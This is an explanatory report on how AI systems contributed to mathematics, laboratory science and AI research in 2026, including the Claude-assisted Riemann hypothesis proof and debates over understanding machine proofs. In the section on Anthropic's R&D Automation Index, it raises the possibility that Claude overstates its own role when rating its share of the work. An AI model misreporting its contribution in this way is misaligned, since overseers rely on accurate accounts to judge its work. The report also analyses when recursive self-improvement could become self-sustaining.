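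Until recently, people had to translate proofs into Lean themselves, which was slow. Fermat's Last Theorem shows how quickly this changed. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him about a year to repair. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to translate the proof into Lean, and people expected it to take years.

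Anthropic reports that Claude completed the proof in Lean in 11 days in 2026. It wrote 13 million lines of code, more than five times the length of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the project, but succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems depended on which. The only mathematical advice they received was occasional instructions about what to do next. Buzzard confirmed that the finished proof assumes only the axioms of mathematics, and he expects the method to uncover errors in published papers.

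This is a clear case of amplification. People chose the question, found the proof and understood it, and AI then checked the proof much more reliably than human referees could.

When AI also finds the proof, the check has to carry more weight. Eight days before the Riemann announcement, Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any formal proof, which Torres lists:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
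2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Computers can do most of the work of answering the last three questions, but someone who knows the mathematics has to answer the first. If a programmer defined "prime number" wrongly, Lean would still accept a valid proof about the wrong numbers. A computer check also can't establish whether a result is new, whether it matters, or who deserves credit for it.

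Formal verification doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the proof. Quanta Magazine reports on another of Alpöge's AI-assisted discoveries, a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. A mathematician at OpenAI formally proved a version of the result. Mohammed Abouzaid warned that although this made people confident in the statement, they had only begun to understand Alpöge's proof and how the formal one relates to it. But mathematicians now think the 1996 paper was wrong, so proofs that people have read and accepted can be wrong too.

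### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying that he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He also claimed to have proved the *generalised Riemann hypothesis*, which extends it to a family of similar functions. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge provided only code in Lean, without an ordinary proof for mathematicians to read.

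Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* traces his starting idea to a human mathematician, Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier part of mathematics. Stepanov's method limits how many points of a certain kind there can be by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of them. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point counts ten times, there can be at most ten such points. The method uses derivatives, which measure rates of change, to show that the zeros repeat.

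Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method doesn't work for the original hypothesis. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations called *theta lifts*, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested the square root of a quantity *X* in the argument.

The work took about six weeks, according to the dates that HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives from Alpöge's note. He began in earnest on 6 October and tried several approaches. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when he and Claude combined several methods, and they reached the generalised Riemann hypothesis the next day. Alpöge set the direction, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned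 that his description of them, which came from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

#### Outside checks

The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and independent mathematicians took about a day to answer Buzzard's questions about it. Sutherland confirmed that the theorem proved is the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib. He compiled every file without errors and found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume the hypothesis.

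He ran other checking programs to rule out a bug in the kernel. One accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. A third reached its limit on five files but accepted them when he raised the limit.

On 21 November the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement, which adds that two of the checking programs have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The checkers also worked from a copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

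These checks leave very little doubt that the theorem is true, but they can't show how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. The evidence for that is Alpöge's own account. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and was about to go public. His account is believable, partly because he plays down his own contribution. In August, by contrast, Anthropic published transcripts of Claude's work on the zeta zeros, so outsiders could see how little Sumner had contributed.

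#### Making the proof readable

Alpöge first said that a written version of the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he called the number a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge guessed that most of it was unnecessary. HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expected mathematicians to shorten it to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

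By 29 November one team had cut the proof's Lean code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, according to Datta (2026) in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page explanation of the central argument. She drew on a simplification by Sernau and a guide by Rubinstein, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Six pages can make the main idea clear to specialists even if they still rely on Lean for the details. People dispute whether that is enough. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people understanding to count as a proof.

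The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", as The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports.

#### A rival draft without AI

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the generalised hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 Anthropic專家稱憑AI破解 史丹福學者另拋證明* reports that the main worry was protecting credit for ideas once someone enters them into an AI system. Masullo had planned to spend another year revising with Brian Conrad, his former supervisor. Conrad criticised Alpöge for publishing a proof he did not yet fully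 understand, and feared that if Masullo's supporters kept quiet, people would conclude that human creativity needs AI.

The draft aims to cover a larger family of functions than Alpöge's proof, but it is unfinished. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that a note on page 522 reminds Masullo to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. Within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find possible problems in the argument. Mathematicians will have to resolve these problems before they can accept the argument, as TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* notes.

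If Masullo repairs the draft, he will have shown that people can still solve the hardest problems without AI, though his work will have taken about a hundred times as long as the six weeks Alpöge worked with Claude.

### Centaurs or successors

The table assigns each part of the research to people or AI, using the five parts that separated the astronomer from the microbiologist.

| Result | Choosing the question | Finding the answer | Checking it | Understanding it | Deciding what to do with it |
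|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | People | AI | Mathematicians accept it | Unclear | People |
| Jacobian counterexample (July) | People | Mostly AI | People | People can follow the calculation | People |
| Zeta zeros (August) | People, then AI | AI, from people's methods | AI, Lean and people | People | People; Claude advised an expert review |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | People | AI, from people's approach | Lean | People still studying it | People |
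| Mass release (October) | People | AI, mostly from one prompt | Lean for many; others uncertain | Partial | People |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | People | Alpöge and Claude; by his account, Claude took the crucial steps | Lean and other programs; people checked the statement | Nobody fully at first; people now have short explanations | People |

These results can be read as *centaur science*, named after the "centaur" teams of people and computers in chess. On this reading, the best work came from experts who knew what to ask and which methods might help. Alpöge had the idea of adapting Stepanov's proof, and Buckmaster saw the promise in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. Sumner and Alpöge both asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, but Sumner's encouragement produced only a related result, while Alpöge's guidance led to a proof.

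This suggests that expertise helped, but it is weak evidence of complementarity. Alpöge worked for six weeks rather than a few days, and he may have had a better version of Claude. Nobody has reported giving the same model the same amount of time without him.

Others see succession in the same facts. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) thinks people will remember November as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of human thinking. He argues that if AI can produce huge numbers of proofs, producing mathematics may no longer be the bottleneck. The October results support him better than the Riemann proof does, because hundreds of them needed hardly any human guidance. The speed surprised experts. Shortly before the announcement, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had speculated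 that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

A count of successes is weak evidence for either succession or amplification, because companies have more reason to announce the problems their systems solve than the ones they don't. First Proof avoided this selective reporting by fixing its ten questions in advance.

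The evidence favours succession in finding answers, at least for well-known open problems that a company chooses to work on. The AI answers still depend heavily on methods that people invented, but so do most human proofs. People have so far understood the results better than the size of the Riemann proof suggested they would, since they extended the August result and produced a short account of the November one within two weeks.

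People also still choose the questions, though this may be less reassuring than it sounds. Erdős and Riemann posed their problems long before there were machines to solve them, and an AI company can take such problems from a list. Deciding what mathematicians should study next is harder, and the results of 2026 barely tested whether AI can do it.

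## How much of laboratory science and AI research do machines now run?

A computer can check a mathematical proof, but checking an idea in biology takes cells, chemicals and often weeks of waiting. AI systems now propose hypotheses, search databases and design molecules, while people still do most of the physical work. AI research is less limited by physical work because most of it happens on computers. It also matters more for succession, since AI that improves AI could speed up everything else AI does.

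### From hypothesis to experiment

The non-profit FutureHouse used its system Robin to look for drugs against dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin's agents read the literature and proposed making a layer of cells behind the retina swallow more of the debris from the light-sensing cells. They suggested a family of drugs called ROCK inhibitors. People tested the candidates on cells, and Robin analysed the measurements and proposed what to test next. The best compound was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

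According to *Robin* (2025), other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, but nobody had proposed them for the dry form on the basis of this effect. People chose the disease and did the experiments, and the agent that analysed the data relied heavily on prompts written by experts. The experiments confirmed an effect on cells, but only clinical trials could show whether ripasudil protects people's sight.

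Google's Co-Scientist, described like Robin in a 2026 Nature paper, uses several agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. A scientist sets the goal and decides which ideas to test. In one trial, cancer specialists picked drugs from its suggestions for treating leukaemia, and some of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. In another, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked how some pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Over several years, his group had worked out that this DNA takes tails from different viruses, but had not yet published the finding. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. However, New Scientist reported that the system had been given the group's 2023 paper, which already described the DNA taking viral tails, so it had to infer only the last step of the group's work.

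Anthropic gave Claude a more routine problem, designing *binders*, small proteins that latch tightly onto a target, as many drugs do. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that Claude found binders for 14 of 15 targets. When the better of two models worked on all the targets in one session, 26.7 per cent of its designs succeeded, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in a typical project. The rate rose to 35.1 per cent when Claude worked on each target separately. Other scientists had already studied these targets extensively, which made comparison easier but may also have made the task easier. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, a step that still takes weeks whatever software is used, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

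### A disputed discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own". Its scientists had given Claude five examples of *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked it to search gene databases for interesting new ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. A similar pattern had led scientists to the gene-editing system CRISPR, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspected that the new system might edit genes too.

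Claude found a cluster of genes, but nobody has shown what it does. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing", while Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results were interesting but preliminary. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a biologist's widely shared complaint that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. By that standard, Claude identified a promising question for people to investigate.

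A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), first published by the New York Times, he says that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and was a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that included them. His group had not published its findings, but it had shared key results with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Anthropic's agents had also analysed the same 2022 experiment that his group had used to identify the RNA genes next to the enzymes.

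Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that Anthropic accepted that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had found the pattern too, more than a year earlier.

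There is good evidence that the Copenhagen group found the system first. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years, and the New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting the research. There is no comparable evidence that Claude learned about the system from Mestre, who says he can't be sure. Two groups searching the same public data could find the same pattern. If Claude found it independently, its agents did in 21 hours a search that Anthropic says can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. If it drew on Mestre's drafts, the agents were partly following a person who had already found the answer. Outsiders would need the training data and the agents' records to tell which happened.

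MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes a broader objection, that AI companies present their systems as discoverers when the systems are tools like microscopes. Claude did more than a microscope can, because it decided which of 3,500 enzymes deserved a closer look. But "on its own" overstates Claude's role, because Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes, supplied the examples and are doing the experiments.

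### Hands, materials and time

Experienced laboratory workers can tell when cells look unhealthy or an experiment is going wrong, often without being able to say how they know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge*, and it is an obstacle for systems that learn mainly from text. Laboratories can avoid much of it by standardising their experiments. Claude didn't need to know how to handle proteins, because it could send its designs to companies that routinely test binders. Robots have done simple biology since at least 2009, when a robot called Adam, at Aberystwyth University, proposed which yeast genes produce certain enzymes and ran experiments to test its ideas. Finding out what an unknown viral system does is much harder to standardise, because someone has to invent the right test.

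Materials and time will probably remain limits for longer. Experiments on cells often have to wait for the cells to divide, and a trial of a drug against gradual blindness has to last long enough for untreated patients to get worse. But these limits slow people down as much as machines, so they delay discoveries without increasing people's share of them. If machines chose the experiments and interpreted the results while technicians carried out the experiments, machines would be producing the knowledge, even though people would still be indispensable.

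### What AI companies measure

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the research organisation's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June.

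This ratio measures how long agents run, so eight hours spent on a hopeless idea count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Like the ratio that An criticised, this ratio would be highest if people contributed almost nothing.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. The success rates also exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are common in open-ended research, so they may miss the work that agents find hardest.

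OpenAI sorted agents' output into categories such as deciding, designing, building and analysing, and found that high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction. However, OpenAI measured output in *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model writes, and choosing a project takes far fewer tokens than writing the code for it. Planning's share would therefore look small even if agents did a good deal of it. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

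Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The figure rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index will be too high if Claude tends to overstate its role. Claude's share of the work could also differ from its share of the progress, for example if it leads many small projects while people lead the few that matter most.

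Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Part of the reason may be that people still review the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

Standard tests of research ability also cover only part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. The test does not cover choosing the questions, designing the studies or writing the code, which people had already done.

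### An open-ended test

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents that had to do more of this themselves. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data differs too much from what a model has learned to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and access to specialised chips. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and researchers who had written the original papers graded the results.

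The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired failing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the study's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had started with hypotheses similar to the authors' own, then abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had asked AI reviewers for comments, and many of the comments described the same problems that the human graders later found. The agents added caveats instead of redesigning their studies.

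Developers might be able to train this weakness away. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the scores for reinforcement learning, which would make open-ended research more like chess. But they can't tell whether the agents' own reviewer was reliable. It rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, and it might have rejected good ones too.

The sample is tiny, and the graders were co-authors of the study who knew that AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan, also co-authors, had already argued that AI's effects would be gradual. These are reasons to be cautious about the exact scores, but some faults were obvious. Both papers, for example, exceeded the conference's page limit despite explicit instructions. When the researchers repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in nearly all the same ways.

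Agents do much better when a program can score their work. For instance, they have outperformed human experts at speeding up the training of small language models. How far agents can automate AI research therefore depends partly on how much of that research consists of improving a known score. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody outside the companies knows how large that share is.

### When would AI progress sustain itself?

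*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that machines could do all AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Good had argued that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause one. But improvements usually become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress therefore slows down unless each gain in AI produces enough extra research to make the next gain at least as quickly, or people keep adding researchers or chips.

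Cunningham and colleagues, economists from several universities and the AI testing organisation METR, call the faster alternative *self-sustaining acceleration*. Their model starts with *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research, and research improves the algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

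*r* × *u* × *c* > 1

- *r* is the return to research, or the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
- *u* is the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.
- *c* is the number of points AI gains each time algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

They estimate that *r* is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. From data on past models, they put *c* at about 6.5. So *u* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

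Nobody has measured *u* directly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive.

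If algorithms became twice as efficient, AI would gain about 4.5 points on these figures, which would increase research effort by nearly half. But research effort would have to double for the next doubling of efficiency to come as quickly, so it would take longer. Even the 9 per cent is probably too high, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a wider METR survey, technical workers reported being only 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI.

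The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, some covering only the first stage of training and others the whole process. The table recalculates the threshold for each, assuming that research effort still triples every year and *c* stays at 6.5.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (*r*) | Extra research needed per point |
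|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, 9 per cent a point would already be enough. But faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reports that coding agents' share of its research computing power grew a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is too uncertain to show that the loop is safely below the threshold, but it gives no good reason to think that AI has crossed it.

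The loop also seems to be getting stronger. The 9 per cent is an average, and recent gains in capability may have added more to research than earlier ones did. Anthropic compared its models' choices of next research step with those of its staff. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. The 15 per cent threshold also leaves out the revenue from better AI, which can pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

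If AI agents began to speed up AI research, the acceleration might not last. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however clever the agents improving it. New ideas also need testing, and experiments accounted for about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024. If agents produced ten times as many ideas, those ideas might just wait longer for chips to test them.

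An acceleration could also be limited to work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Better algorithms would then make AI much faster at improving algorithms without giving it the judgement that the agents lacked in Kirgis and colleagues' test. People would still have to choose promising questions and recognise when a project had failed. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but note that it could spread if agents found a way for AI to learn from much less data.

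AI companies could narrow these estimates by publishing data they already have, such as how much they spend on running AI agents for their own research. Cunningham and colleagues found no such figures for any company, although this spending is one of the main clues to how much more research better AI would produce.

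## Can people understand knowledge that machines produce?

Computer checks have convinced mathematicians that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but James Maynard said nobody yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If people know something whenever they have a reliable source for it, machines that are usually right can increase human knowledge without explaining anything. But people may not come to understand more, which amplification also requires.

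### Epistemic opacity

Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity in a 2009 paper on computer simulation. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if she doesn't then know everything that matters to its result. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given the kind of being she is, she could never know all of those things. A payroll program is opaque to most of the staff it pays, but not essentially opaque, because any of them could learn how it works.

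People may be unable to follow a machine's result because they lack the time, because the explanation is poor or missing, or because no human mind could grasp it. A group of people can divide up a long proof, and a good writer can improve a bad explanation, so only the third cause makes a result inherently impossible for people to understand.

### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers began to argue about computer proofs after 1976, when the *four-colour theorem* became the first major theorem proved with a computer's brute force, as Deccan Herald's *AI coming for mathematics, too* notes. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some maps need five and considered the smallest of them. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, at least one of which this map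 would have to contain. A computer then showed that if a map needing five colours contained any of these arrangements, a smaller map would also need five, so the smallest one can't exist. The calculations took over a thousand hours, and nobody could check them all by hand.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this proof changed what a proof is:

1. Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, which means going through it and seeing for themselves that each step holds.
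2. Nobody can survey the four-colour proof, because a computer did an essential part of it.
3. So anyone who accepts the proof is using a new idea of proof, in which some of the evidence comes from an experiment with a machine.

Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who proves many results that other Martians can follow. Simon then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to read, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought relying on a computer was similar, although people have better reasons to trust a computer because they know how it works.

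The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people find out that it is correct, not part of what makes it a proof. In his view, the computer changed only the method of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that traditional proofs also depend on experience. For example, someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper trusts her eyesight, her memory and the marks she has made.

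People have also always relied on results they haven't checked. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes mathematics as so specialised that experts in one area can often barely understand a summary of work in another. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked specialists in formal proof to check one of his arguments by computer, because nobody else knew the subject well enough. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees had earlier spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the best way to pack spheres but could not certify all of it.

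This is a good reply to the view that a mathematician must check every step herself. But when she relies on a colleague's theorem, she usually assumes that the colleague understands it. Scholze understood his argument before the computer checked it. Appel and Haken understood their method too, and a patient person could have worked through some of the arrangements, lacking only the time to do them all.

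Time was also a large part of the problem with the Riemann proof. At ten seconds a line, reading the original 17 million lines of code full-time would take about 24 years. Reading the shortened version of 76,000 lines would take about five weeks, but the reader might still not see why the proof works.

The mathematician William Thurston thought that few people had really doubted the four-colour theorem. In a 1994 essay, he wrote that the controversy showed a continuing desire to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true. Tymoczko's critics make a good case that people do know the theorem is true, but knowing this doesn't satisfy the desire to understand the proof.

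Knowing that something is true can be very useful, even to people who don't understand why it is true. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof of the hypothesis would remove that assumption from all of them, even if no one understood it. People would know more than before, but they couldn't use the ideas in the proof to solve other problems until they understood them.

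### Problems as a measure of understanding

When the mathematician Timothy Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Gowers (2026) recalls in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that he began by trying to work out why the difference between successive cubes is never a cube. The first five cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. Their differences are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are 6 and 6. He discovered that taking differences repeatedly also turns fourth powers into a row of 24s, and *n*th powers into a row of *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. He didn't prove the theorem, but because he had found these sequences himself, he understood them much better when he later studied them at school.

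Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, fear that AI will make such learning rarer. They published their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Mathematicians aim to understand, and solving problems is both a means to understanding and a *proxy* for it, or an indirect measure.
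2. The proxy worked because solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students.
3. AI companies solve problems to demonstrate their models, and they can do so without anyone going through this process.
4. So a solved problem no longer shows that people understand more, and solving problems in bulk could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

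Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, compares AI proofs to being dropped by air on the summit of Everest, which is very different from climbing it. Similarly, if teachers train pupils only to pass an exam, the marks go up but stop showing how much the pupils know.

The medallists' concern is partly about students, and Gowers's story both supports and weakens it. He learned a lot from a problem he couldn't solve, without knowing that Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. A child can still learn from a problem that somebody else has solved, as pupils do with textbooks. A doctoral student loses more, because she needs a new result to get her degree and may spend three years on a problem that a machine solves the week before she finishes.

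Their claim that solutions no longer indicate understanding fits some results better than others. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two of Alpöge's discoveries. Mathematicians quickly understood the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which showed them that they had been approaching the problem wrongly. A month later, Alpöge and the AI made enormous progress on *Hadamard matrices*, square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nothing indicated how they had done it. Without an explanation, nobody could tell from the result whether it contained a useful new idea.

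The Riemann proof may contain a great deal of new mathematics. In March, Tao had said that people prize the problem because they are fairly sure that solving it requires a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge's letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes an "astounding amount of mathematics" in the proof. If he is right, people can still get new ideas from a solved problem, but they have to look for them after the solution has appeared.

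Other mathematicians had raised similar worries in June in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). They write that a proof gives both certainty that its conclusion is true and an understanding of why. They fear that researchers will choose questions because machines can answer them, and that "broader understanding of the field may be permanently lost". The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration.

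Unlike the medallists, they make detailed recommendations. For example, they suggest that mathematical organisations might require people to describe the central arguments of any proof that a machine finds. People would still have to find the time to write these descriptions and to read them.

### Replies to the medallists

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has changed before, as geometric constructions gave way to algebra, then to numerical methods and computer-assisted proofs. The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians have always used theorems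 they don't fully understand, because expertise is selective. On his view, machine proofs give them more theorems to use, and having so many proofs will make them think harder about which ones are worth understanding.

Nguyen also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Working out longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge, but today a satellite receiver does it for people who know nothing about the method, and nobody misses the old skill. He thinks that if machines can solve the most celebrated problems with enough computing power, those problems weren't as hard as they seemed.

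Nguyen is right that people understand selectively, but somebody still has to understand each part. People have read the thousands of pages about finite groups, which makes them different from thousands of pages that nobody has read. Likewise, the sailor in his satellite navigation example can ignore how the system works only while engineers understand it well enough to repair it. His point about usefulness is stronger, because someone who needs only the answer loses little if the proof is unreadable, as long as the answer is reliable.

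Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, complains in the same publication that the medallists left too much out. He finds it obvious that companies have commercial aims, and notes that Tao himself had spent years encouraging mathematicians to engage with AI. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But universities have long judged mathematicians by counting their papers, and he thinks it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. In his view, the medallists missed a chance to call for universities to change what they reward.

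Others had made similar complaints about how mathematicians are rewarded. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis describes mathematicians who privately lament the obsession with being first to prove a theorem, since everyone knows the hard work is often making sense of existing results. Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University told a Mint columnist that shared understanding was always the real product, that published theorems were only "residue", and that AI has "called the bluff" of the system.

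This criticism doesn't refute the medallists. If universities already relied too heavily on counting theorems, a machine that produces theorems without understanding makes that mistake more serious. But Doğan is right about where a remedy could begin, because mathematicians have more control over hiring than over OpenAI.

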